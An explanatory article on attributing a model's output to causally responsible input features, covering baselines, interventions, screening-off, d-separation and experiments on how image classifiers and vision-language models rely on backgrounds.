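# Attributing a model's output to the input features that cause it rather than to background context

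## What an attribution claims, and the causal terms it uses

Feature attribution is the task of identifying which parts of an input account for a machine-learning model's output. The parts may be columns of a table, regions of an image, or words and sentences of a text. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who wants to see which pixels of an X-ray led a network to predict an illness, so that she can check them against her own judgement. Developers can also use attributions to check whether an accurate model relies on the right evidence or on accidental patterns in its training data.

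*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a BeerAdvocate review given to a classifier that predicts whether the beer rated well for smell. The reviewer describes a dark gold beer with a modest head, a hoppy smell with a hint of grapefruit, and a tart taste like grapefruit rind. The label for smell and the classifier's prediction are both positive. Which sentences produced the prediction?

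Beers that smell good also tend to taste good, so a network trained on many such reviews could rely on the smell sentence, the taste sentence, or both. The smell sentence is the obvious candidate, but the network would predict "positive" in each case, so a correct prediction does not show which sentence it relied on.

A *feature* is a part of the input that can receive credit, such as a column, a pixel region, a token (a word or piece of a word) or a sentence. The analyst chooses how large the features are, and sentences are enough here. The *output* is the number the model returns for the class in question, such as a probability of 0.93 for "good smell". An *attribution* identifies which features account for that output, either by giving each feature a score or by selecting a subset of them.

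The blog post on *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the scored version as follows. Let F be the network, a function from n numbers to a score between 0 and 1. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the input and x′ a baseline input. An attribution for F at x relative to x′ is a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x).

The *baseline* is the value or distribution that stands in for a removed feature. The definition needs one because saying that something caused an outcome implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, the post uses an all-black image, which the network scores near zero for every object of interest. For the beer review, the analyst might use an empty text, an average review, or the same review with the grapefruit replaced by a complaint about stale cereal. The scores can change with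 the choice of baseline.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a small example in which the choice of baseline greatly changes the attributions. The model adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2, and the case to explain is (2, 2), with output 4. Relative to the baseline (1, 1), each input contributes 1. Now suppose the baseline is the average case, and the first input equals 2 in 90% of cases but the second in only 10%. The inputs average 1.9 and 1.1, so the average output is 3. The first input contributes 0.1 of the difference between 4 and 3, and the second contributes 0.9. Earlier writers considered this unequal split a defect because the function treats its two inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, because a value that is nearly always present explains little about why this case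 differs from the average.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common baselines, including a vector of zeros, a draw from the training data, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, so scores mean little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

### Seeing a value and setting a value

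A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from its direct causes and from factors outside the model. The model's *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but only the equations specify how.

Liu and colleagues supply numbers for a model of the beer reviews, and three of its variables are enough to begin with. Let U be 1 if the beer comes from a reputable brand and 0 if not, let T be 1 if the taste sentence is favourable, and let S be 1 if the smell sentence is favourable. The equations are:

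- U is 1 or 0 with equal chance.
- T equals U, except in one case in ten, when it takes the other value.
- S equals U, except in one case in ten, independently of T.

The graph is T ← U → S. The brand, which the data do not include, affects both sentences, and neither sentence affects the other.

Suppose a reader *sees* a favourable taste sentence. This is evidence about the brand, and it raises the chance that U = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a favourable smell sentence then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

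Now suppose an editor goes through the reviews, strikes out whatever they have on taste and pastes in praise. The editor has *set* T to 1. An *intervention* is an act of this kind: it sets a variable to a value from outside and lets everything downstream follow. In the model, one replaces the equation for T with "T = 1" and leaves the other equations alone; in the graph, one deletes the arrow from U to T. The praise is now no evidence about the brand. U is still 1 half the time, and the chance that S = 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

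P(S = 1 | T = 1) = 0.82, but P(S = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5.

The gap carries over to the rating. Liu and colleagues assume that whoever assigns the smell label Y looks only at the comments on smell, and agrees with them nine times in ten. Seeing a favourable taste sentence then puts the chance of a positive label at 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, while setting the taste sentence leaves it at 0.5. For the smell sentence the two figures agree: the chance of a positive label is 0.9 whether one sees S = 1 or sets it. (Once S is known, T carries no further information about Y; in the usual term, S *screens off* T from Y.)

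The same point holds when the odds are uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. On days when she eats a banana, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65. If she decides to eat one whatever her potassium level, the chance is 0.26, the same as her overall chance on any day. Someone who mistook 0.65 for the effect of bananas would give them up for no benefit.

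The data alone do not determine the second figure. If the taste sentence directly influenced the smell sentence (the graph T → S), the same reviews could arise with the same 0.82, but the editor's pasted praise would then raise the chance of a favourable smell sentence to 0.82 as well. To find the second figure, someone has to supply the graph or do the experiment. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) distinguishes its subject as one that studies the consequences of interventions and needs assumptions beyond those that suffice for association.

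### A trained network as a causal model

The graph of a trained network is known. Each unit computes its value from the units in the layer below by a formula that can be written down from the weights, and these formulas are structural equations. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state this as a proposition in *Neural Network Attributions* for feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. They add that the hidden units can be removed by substituting each formula into the next. This leaves a model with the inputs, the output and one equation, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ), in which the inputs are the causes and the output is the effect. The outside factors are whatever produced the inputs. To intervene, one edits the input and runs the network again.

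A model's inputs cause its output, even though the things those inputs describe often stand in different causal relations. For example, a disease causes a symptom, but a network that predicts the disease takes the symptom as its input. Janzing and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing the true features of the object from the values someone enters into the algorithm. These ordinarily coincide, but someone can type "fever" into the symptom column for a patient who has none, which changes the prediction without changing the patient's health. The symptom column can cause the predicted disease while the actual disease causes the symptom, because the prediction is a property of the system and not of the patient. The only causal fact one needs to predict what an edited input will do is that the inputs cause the output.

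The same separation answers a worry about correlated inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that painting over a patch of the image need not change the pixels beside it. The pixels are alike because of a hidden common cause, not because one affects another. They note that their assumption that inputs do not cause one another fails in one important case, when a network takes its own last output as its next input. An early input then affects later ones through the network's output.

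Some researchers want attributions to account for the causal links among the features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) starts from a causal graph over the features and requires each feature's score to include its indirect effect through other features as well as its direct effect. If a patient's age affects her blood pressure, age should then receive credit for part of the blood-pressure column's effect on the prediction. The network is the same whether or not the attribution includes these links, and its inputs cause its output either way, but the intervention differs. To leave the links out, the analyst changes the age column and holds blood pressure fixed, whereas including them means that blood pressure also changes as it would in an older patient. The two interventions answer different questions, and only the second requires a graph of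 how the features affect one another in the world.

Knowing the whole function does not determine how to divide credit among its inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function y = ab with the baseline (2, 2), where y = 4, and the input (3, 5), where y = 15. Raising a alone adds 2, raising b alone adds 6, and raising both adds 11. The remaining 3 comes from raising a and b together, and how to assign it is still a choice even though the result of every intervention is known.

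### Two targets: the label and the output

An attribution may therefore be after either of two things. One is the outcome in the world: the rating a beer receives, the course of a disease. The other is the model's output. *CAS* (2026) sets them side by side as formulas. For the model the quantity to explain is

f(x) − f_base,

the prediction for this input minus a reference prediction. For the world it is

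E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x],

the expected difference, for cases like x, between the outcome under one course of action and the outcome under another. The first contains no Y and the second contains no f, so nothing obliges them to give the same answer.

Photographs of wolves often have snow in them, and a classifier may respond to the snow. The snow then causes the output "wolf", but it does not make the animal a wolf. In the beer reviews, if a network relies on the sentence about taste, that sentence causes the network's output, but under Liu and colleagues' assumption it does not cause the smell label. An attribution that reports the network's reliance on taste is correct about the network, even if it looks odd to a reader who knows which sentence ought to matter.

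*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) works through five small causal graphs in which the two targets sometimes agree and sometimes differ. Y is the outcome in the world.

| Causal graph | Feature | Does setting the feature change Y? | Does the feature help a predictor that also sees the other columns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y | X₁ | Yes | Yes |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | Yes | Yes |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | Yes | No: X₂ carries all of its effect |
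| X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | No | No: Z already gives the information |
| Y → X₁ | X₁ | No | Yes |
| X₁ → C ← Y | C | No | Yes |

The third row shows the less familiar kind of divergence. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, a model that has the blood-pressure reading can ignore the drug feature, and changing that feature will then not change its prediction. A doctor who took the resulting low score to mean that the drug does nothing would be badly wrong. The table's last column shows what would help a predictor, which may differ from what a particular trained network relies on, since networks can rely on useless features or ignore useful ones.

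A feature's effect on the real label also depends on how the label was produced, unlike its effect on the model's output. Suppose the drinker who wrote the review also gave the score, right after smelling the beer. The beer's actual smell would then cause both the sentence about smell and the score, so rewriting the sentence afterwards would not change the score. The sentence would not be a cause of the label, but it could still be the whole cause of the network's prediction. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misreading where the stakes are high, and that the assumptions needed to infer causal effects from attributions are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

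Attributing a model's output means separating the features that drive it from the rest of the input. People tend to call the rest background or context, and they may mean any of several things by that. A *correlate* varies with a cause of the output but has no effect on the output. The sentence about taste is a correlate, for example, if the network responds only to the sentence about smell. A *standing condition* is a feature that the output does depend on but that stays the same across the cases being compared. It is like the oxygen that a gas grill's flame needs, which people don't mention because it is always there. A *diffuse influence* is an effect spread over many features, each of which changes the output very little, as when the general warmth of a review raises its score although no single word does much.

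## Screening-off: when one feature makes another uninformative

A correlate can predict an output nearly as well as the feature that causes it, so predictive power alone does not show which of them deserves the credit. One remedy needs only observed frequencies. Take cases that agree on feature A, and see whether feature B still makes a difference to the outcome Y. If it makes none, A *screens off* B from Y:

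P(Y | A, B) = P(Y | A)

for every combination of values that occurs.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in *The Direction of Time* (1956) to explain correlations between events that do not affect each other. His common-cause principle holds that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then an earlier event causes both and screens off each from the other.

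The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to one of Reichenbach's examples. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat together, and on one night in ten the food is bad. Each of them then falls ill with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 on other nights. Each is ill on 17% of nights, so if the illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Learning that the leading man is ill therefore raises the probability that the leading lady is ill from 0.17 to 0.43. For someone who already knows that the food was bad, learning that he is ill changes nothing, because her probability of being ill is 0.8 either way.

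The principle applies to kinds of event, so it can't establish what happened on a given night. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 0.88, so on about one such night in eight the food was fine and they fell ill for separate reasons. Attributions usually concern a single output, and a pattern that holds across a dataset may not hold for that output.

### Salmon's rule

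Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, used screening-off to say what makes an explanation good. He was arguing against the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an event meant showing that it was to be expected. Suppose someone casts a dissolving spell on some table salt and drops it into water. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, so the result was to be expected, but the spell explains nothing because unhexed salt dissolves just as reliably. An attribution that selects a subset of features can make the same mistake. If the smell sentence is enough to produce the output, then so is the smell sentence together with a remark about the bottle, even though the remark contributes nothing.

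The spell does not change the probability of dissolving. A falling barometer does change the probability of a storm, although it causes no storms, and this was the harder objection. Salmon replied that the drop in atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer:

P(storm | barometer falls, pressure falls) = P(storm | pressure falls) ≠ P(storm | barometer falls).

Salmon made the inequality part of his definition, so the relation runs only one way. The barometer does not screen off the pressure, because it sometimes falls when the weather is not changing. It may be faulty or, as he suggests, graduate students may be playing a joke. Under his *screening-off rule*, a feature that another feature screens off loses its explanatory value.

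Salmon thought that screening-off could handle the barometer example without a separate concept of cause, but the rule is too weak for that. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed Salmon's work, points out that its notation does not distinguish P(Y | X = x) from P(Y | do(X = x)), although Salmon understood the difference and appealed to experiments when he needed it.

The rule also discounts real causes. Salmon applies it to measles, where the presence of the virus makes the patient's contact with an infected person irrelevant. Yet that contact caused the measles by transmitting the virus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that Reichenbach had guarded against this by letting an event disqualify a supposed cause only if the event happened no later than that cause.

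The same problem arises in any layered network. The output depends on the input only through the last hidden layer, so the values in that layer screen off every input feature. Salmon's rule would then give no credit to any pixel or sentence, so it is useful for attribution only if the analyst compares input features only with one another.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Whether one variable screens off another depends on how the arrows run between them. With three variables there are three basic arrangements:

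- In a *chain*, A → B → C, the middle variable passes on the effect. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection, so among people who already have HIV, the way they caught it should make no difference to their chance of developing AIDS.
- In a *fork*, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause, like the bad food.
- In a *collider*, A → B ← C, the middle variable is a common effect.

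In chains and forks, the two end variables are normally dependent, and the middle one screens them off from each other. In colliders, by contrast, the end variables are independent until someone learns the value of the middle one.

*D-separation* extends this to graphs of any size. The blog post *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) describes the procedure, which is to trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each path is blocked. *Conditioning* on a variable means taking its value as known. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks any path through that chain or fork. A collider blocks its path unless we condition on it or on anything it causes. If every path is blocked, the conditioning variables d-separate the two.

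In the beer reviews, the only path between the taste sentence T and the smell label Y is T ← U → S → Y. It contains a fork at the brand U and a chain at the smell sentence S, so conditioning on either blocks it. The data do not include the brand, so in practice we have to condition on S.

The *causal Markov condition* links such a graph to the observed frequencies. It holds that a variable's direct causes screen it off from every other variable except its own effects, direct and indirect. For graphs without cycles, this is equivalent to saying that d-separated variables are independent given the variables that separate them. It is also equivalent to saying that the probability of any complete case is a product with one factor for each variable:

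P(U, T, S, Y) = P(U) × P(T | U) × P(S | U) × P(Y | S).

A reputable brand with two favourable sentences and a positive label, for instance, has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645.

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the screening-off condition holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes and an outside factor, and the outside factors are independent of one another. A trained network has such functions by construction, since it computes each internal variable from its direct causes by a formula. The processes in the world that produced the inputs may not meet these requirements.

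The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Knowing that the process ran does not separate the two, since they still occur together every time. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has found such a factory. For attribution, more ordinary failures matter more:

- **A missing cause.** If the reviewer's mood also affects both sentences, the brand alone will not screen off one from the other.
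- **Coarse features.** Suppose the label depends on how strongly the reviewer praises the smell, but the analyst records only "favourable" or "unfavourable". The taste sentence may then carry information about the strength of the praise, and it will look relevant when it is not.
- **Overlapping features.** Two image patches that share pixels are correlated because they are partly the same thing, and no cause needs to connect them.

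Something that screens off two variables from each other is not necessarily their common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns. For example, the smell sentence screens off the taste sentence from the label but does not cause the taste sentence.

### From the data back to the graph

So far the reasoning has gone from a known graph to the data. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference from data to graph as depending on two bridge principles, one from correlations to causal connections and the other from missing correlations to missing connections. In the usual formulation, the first is the causal Markov condition. The second is the *graph-faithfulness assumption* that every conditional independence in the data comes from the causal graph rather than from coincidence or exact dependence.

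This assumption can fail. Suppose one gene codes for a protein and also suppresses a second gene that codes for the same protein. If the two effects cancel exactly, the first gene will look irrelevant to the protein even though it affects the protein in two ways.

Even with both principles, several graphs can fit the same data. If S screens off T from Y, the arrows could run T → S → Y, T ← S ← Y or T ← S → Y. Only a collider, T → S ← Y, would produce a different pattern. The screening-off therefore does not show that the smell sentence causes the label, since the label might have caused the sentence. Liu and colleagues rule this out because annotators read the text before assigning the label. A network computes its output from its input, so its output cannot have caused the input.

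The difference also affects which features are useful. A variable's *Markov blanket* consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Together these screen it off from everything else in the graph. The other causes belong in the blanket because an effect is a collider. For example, once we know a patient has a fever, learning that she has flu makes malaria less likely.

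A disease's Markov blanket includes its symptoms, so using them helps a model predict the disease. A model's output normally has no effects among the model's input features, so its blanket within the input is the set of features the model uses, unless the model takes its earlier outputs as later inputs.

### One set of reviews, two targets

The table shows the beer model's predictions for 1,000 reviews. The last column gives the output of a classifier that uses only the taste sentence and returns "positive" whenever that sentence is favourable.

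| Smell sentence | Taste sentence | Reviews | Positive smell labels | "Positive" outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 410 | 369 | 410 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 410 | 41 | 0 |

As before, whether a review praises the taste is a good clue to its smell label. Of the 500 reviews that praise the taste, 378 have a positive smell label, compared with 122 of the 500 that do not.

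Among reviews that praise the smell, the label is positive in 369 of the 410 cases where the taste sentence is also favourable and in 81 of the 90 where it is not, a fraction of 0.9 in both groups. Among reviews that criticise the smell, both fractions are 0.1. The smell sentence therefore screens off the taste sentence, since once the smell sentence is known, the taste sentence doesn't help predict the label.

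The taste sentence, however, does not screen off the smell sentence. Among reviews that praise the taste, 90% are labelled positive if the smell sentence is favourable and 10% if it is not.

For the classifier's output, the answers are reversed. The taste sentence screens off the smell sentence, because every review that praises the taste is classified as "positive", whatever it says about the smell. Smell does not screen off taste. Among the reviews that praise the smell, the output is "positive" for all 410 with a favourable taste sentence and for none of the other 90. On its own, the smell sentence still looks like a strong influence, because the classifier returns "positive" for 82% of reviews that praise the smell and 18% of those that criticise it.

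The classifier agrees with the label in 756 of the 1,000 cases, but this accuracy alone does not show that it learned anything about smell. Screening-off identifies the right sentence for each target, provided the analyst uses the right target in the formula.

The test gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't show how unequally a model weighs two features. If a classifier gave the smell sentence 99% of the weight and the taste sentence 1%, neither would screen off the other. One can instead measure how much dependence remains, as Liu and colleagues do when they train a model to select the evidence for a label.

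### Features that always agree

The calculation depends on the 180 reviews in which the two sentences disagree. If reviewers always praised both smell and taste or criticised both, the two middle rows of the table would be empty. If the label still followed the smell sentence nine times in ten, the chance of a positive label would be 0.9 whether we condition on favourable smell, favourable taste, or both.

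By the definition at the start of this section, each sentence now screens off the other. Under Salmon's stricter definition neither does, because the inequality fails. Under either definition, nobody could tell from these reviews which sentence the annotators had used. A classifier that read only the smell sentence would also agree on every review with one that read only the taste sentence.

Collecting more reviews of the same kind would not help. Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities determine a single causal graph if the analyst knows the time order of the variables, there are no hidden common causes, the graph satisfies the Markov condition and has no superfluous arrows, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Two sentences that always agree violate the last condition.

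They violate the graph-faithfulness assumption as well. The smell sentence causes the label directly, yet once someone knows the taste sentence, the smell sentence adds no information. That independence comes from the perfect agreement and has no counterpart in the graph. (Exact dependence of this kind is common inside networks.)

An analyst can test whether a classifier uses taste or smell by replacing a review's praise for the taste with a complaint. The output will change if the classifier uses only taste, but not if it uses only smell. To learn which feature the label depends on, the analyst would have to give the edited review to an annotator.

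Exact copies occur, for example, when a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Near copies are more common and cause a milder version of the same problem. If the two sentences agreed 99% of the time, they would differ in only about ten reviews in 1,000, and a few odd labels among those ten could reverse the result.

### When conditioning creates a dependence

Comparing cases that agree on some variable usually removes misleading associations, but it creates one if that variable is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Once the effect is known to have occurred, ruling out one cause makes the other more likely. This is called *explaining away*, or Berkson's paradox.

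A model's output is a collider whenever two features affect it. Suppose the smell and taste sentences in a review are independent and each is favourable half the time. A classifier returns "positive" if at least one is favourable, so it will label 750 of 1,000 reviews positive. An analyst who wants to understand these outputs might collect those 750 and look for patterns.

Among the reviews that the classifier called positive, every one that criticises the taste praises the smell, since otherwise it would have been called negative. Only half of those that praise the taste also praise the smell. The analyst would find a strong negative relation between two unrelated sentences, and might conclude that reviewers rarely praise both. The relation comes entirely from selecting cases by their output, and would disappear if the analyst added the 250 reviews that the classifier called negative.

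Adding a column to a model can have the same effect. *d-Separation Without Tears* considers seven variables along a path, x – r – s – t – u – v – y, whose arrows collide only at t. An eighth variable, p, is an effect of t. The post then fits a regression that predicts y from p, r and x:

y = c₁p + c₂r + c₃x.

The graph alone shows that c₃ is zero, because r blocks the path from x. Although r by itself carries no information about y, its coefficient will generally not be zero, because the column p is an effect of the collider and including it opens the path between r and y.

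An attribution that gives r some credit would describe the regression correctly, but it would be wrong about the world because changing r would not change y. If p were not among the columns, the regression would have given r no weight.

### Leaves and trunks

In an online forum discussion about interpreting networks, one participant doubted that screening-off was very interesting unless it held between features a person could understand. They asked who would care that a particular pixel screens off a particular hidden unit. Another participant agreed that many such pairs are uninteresting, but suggested a case in which the relation would be useful.

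Suppose an image classifier has one hidden representation that seems to stand for leaves and another that seems to stand for a trunk. The leaf representation helps to predict the class "tree", but the trunk representation does not. One possible reason is that leaves screen off trunks, which could happen if every trunk in the training images appeared with leaves.

If trunks always came with leaves, a trunk would still be a good sign of a tree to someone who had not looked for leaves, but it would add nothing once the leaves were known. A feature unrelated to the class also adds nothing, so an analyst who checks only what the trunk contributes alongside the leaves can't tell whether it is screened off by the leaves or unrelated to trees. Measuring how well the trunk predicts "tree" on its own would distinguish the two cases.

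Neither measurement shows whether the network would recognise a leafless tree. If no training image had a trunk without leaves, the analyst can't find out from the frequencies, for the same reason as with the two sentences that always agreed. The analyst has to test the network on a photograph of a bare tree, or on one with the leaves painted out.

The doubt about interpretable features is fair as a point about usefulness. Whether one variable screens off another doesn't depend on anyone having named them, but "leaves screen off trunks" is informative only if the names are right. If the supposed trunk unit actually responds to any dark vertical stripe, the sentence can be false even if the calculation is correct. As the second participant conceded, causal analysis does not solve the problem of assigning names. Input features such as sentences and table columns mostly avoid this problem, since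 a person can read them directly.

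## What counts as background context

The tables of beer reviews covered correlates, and screening-off gave the right answer as long as the analyst used the right target in the formula. Standing conditions and diffuse influences are harder, because screening-off can discard them even though the output depends on them.

### Snow behind a wolf

Suppose an image classifier has to tell wolves from huskies, and most of the wolves in its training photographs stand on snow. Someone who has seen the animal clearly learns nothing more about the correct label from the ground under it, so the screening-off criterion counts the snow as background context.

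The classifier may still use it, since training rewards a network for matching the labels and snow helps with that. To find out, an analyst can put each animal on each kind of ground and record the score for "wolf". The scores might look like this:

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Husky | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Replacing grass with snow raises the score by 0.35 for the wolf and 0.45 for the husky. Replacing the husky with the wolf raises it only slightly more, by 0.40 on snow and 0.50 on grass. Each feature affects the score even when the other is held fixed. If the classifier answers "wolf" whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it mislabels the husky on snow, and the snow is a cause of that answer.

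### Experiments that change the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a test of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted some of the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set, the new background came from the object's own class, and in another, from a class picked at random. Both sets carry the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

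A ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Of the 20 percentage points lost between the originals and the random backgrounds, about 14 came from the pasting or from losing the original background, and 6 came from the change of class. Without the same-class backgrounds as a control, the effect of changing the class would have looked more than three times as large. The gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes tested.

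Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. Because they searched for backgrounds that cause errors, this figure is weak evidence of how the network behaves on ordinary photographs.

How much a network uses the background depends on its training. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, and it identified only 15% of images from the background alone, compared with 11% for guessing. It was 17.3 points more accurate than a normally trained network on test images with random backgrounds, but less accurate on unaltered photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

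Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how closely objects matched their backgrounds. They made 1,137 empty backgrounds by removing the objects from ImageNet photographs and filling the holes, then pasted in objects from 918 classes. They ranked the pairings by the distance between the pasted object's class and the original object's class in the final layers of ten trained classifiers, where a hen, for example, is close to other birds. Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest pairs and the most distant.

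Because the distances come from classifiers, the result might be partly built in. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline with distances from networks pretrained in other ways, but distances based on language or on the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings gave curves of a different shape. An "unrelated" background here is therefore unrelated as measured by a vision model, and a person may judge it differently. For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew, and these more often showed human surroundings than nature.

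The models still rely mainly on the object. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs. When only the background was left, six representative models predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In one network, ViT-B/16, some of the errors on pasted images occurred even though many patches, examined separately, still indicated the right object. In those cases the background had not hidden the object, but the evidence for the object did not carry through to the final answer.

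Swapping an image's background changes the particular scene as well as the type of scene. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing swaps between types with swaps within a type, across 23,176 images that keep the bird, its position and its size fixed. Changing the type of background moved the model's margin for its original answer 1.39 to 1.93 times as far as changing to another scene of the same type. The type therefore matters, but much of the effect of a simple swap would have occurred with any new scene. The paper lists varied scenes and traces of pasting as limits on a causal reading.

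Results vary more for models that answer questions about images. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that masking the background raised object recognition from 62% to 71% in LLaVA but lowered it from 91% to 76% in InternVL. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background helps when the object is clear, but keeping it helps when only the object's silhouette remains. How much the background contributes may therefore vary, even for one model.

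Some studies of these models compare existing images without editing them. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) compared photographs of objects with and without their usual surroundings. GPT-4o-mini recognised the object in 88.0% of the photographs with those surroundings and 67.6% of those without. The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the photographs. A fire hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden. For each kind of object, Hosseini and colleagues also report the candidate cue with the largest gap, which tends to make the reported gaps larger, although they checked them against a random baseline.

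Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the image the same and changed the question. For example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat in a photograph of a baseball field, and the correct answer was "yes" both times. Across 50 such pairs, changing the question lowered GPT-5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed objects against false alarms, from 100 to about 61. Li and colleagues attribute the fall entirely to the clash between object and scene, because the images are identical. But the objects are different, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat. On their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the sizes of these gaps may be out of date.

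### Object features and context features

The swapping experiments require a boundary between the object and the background. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021), in *Extracting Causal Visual Features for Limited Label Classification*, attribute a division of this kind to Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2017). As they describe it, causal features lie within the body of the object and context features surround it.

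Whether a feature lies inside or outside an object is a poor guide to whether it is a cause or an effect of the object's presence, though. A car's wheels are in the picture because the car is, whereas the road around it may be the reason the car is there. Either the wheels or the road can cause a classifier's output.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib define causal features, C, as those that make the predicted class P more likely, and context features, B, as those that help to tell P from some other class Q without necessarily causing the prediction of P. They then try to remove B from a heatmap made by Grad-CAM, a common method for showing which regions of an image support a class.

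Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer contains a number of small maps, or channels, each of which has high values wherever some pattern appears in the image. The method calculates how strongly the class score responds to each channel k, which gives a weight αₖ, and adds up the weighted maps Aₖ:

G = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Prabhushankar and AlRegib take the resulting heatmap to show C and B together.

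To estimate B, they repeat the calculation with three other targets in place of the class score. The first resulting map highlights features that answer "why P or Q?", the second "why neither P nor Q?", and the third "why not P with complete confidence?" They subtract the second and third maps from the first, treat the remainder as context, and subtract it from the Grad-CAM heatmap. The number of calculations doubles with every extra class, so the method suits problems with only a few classes.

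They tested it on 349 COVID-positive and 463 COVID-negative CT scans. The regions that remained after the subtraction took 15% fewer bits to encode than the Grad-CAM regions, and networks given only those regions were about 3% more accurate on average. When the regions came from a ResNet-18 and other networks classified the masked scans, the new method beat Grad-CAM in 19 of 20 comparisons. With regions from a ResNet-34, the advantage disappeared. The paper reports ten wins out of 20, but its table shows seven wins and two ties.

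These results show that smaller regions can be enough for a classifier, but they don't show that the subtracted regions were mere context. The method aims for the set C without B, which leaves out anything in both. Snow could easily be in both, since it can raise the score for "wolf" and also distinguish wolves from huskies.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib say they avoid interventions because intervening on whatever produces a CT scan may be impossible or unethical. But explaining the network requires changing only the scan, and they do this themselves when they mask regions to evaluate the method. They then measure whether the network's answers match the diagnosis. To test the attribution, they would need to measure whether the network's answers stay the same after masking.

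In one example, Grad-CAM missed the infected area and the supposedly causal region lay in the bottom right of the scan, yet the network classified that region more confidently. The paper suggests that context makes heatmaps easier for people to read, while causal features help the network classify. It's also possible that the network relied on something in that region that was unrelated to the disease.

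### Why people name the match and not the oxygen

A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, but people who explain the flame mention only the striking. The *causal selection problem* is to explain why people name so few of the things an event depended on.

John Stuart Mill thought people had no principled reason for singling out some conditions as causes and treating the rest as background. He held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that people leave some out because listeners will take them for granted. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, objects that people's choices are too regular for Mill's account. People asked about a broken window mention the brick and not the absence of a wall in its path, without any discussion of what to take for granted.

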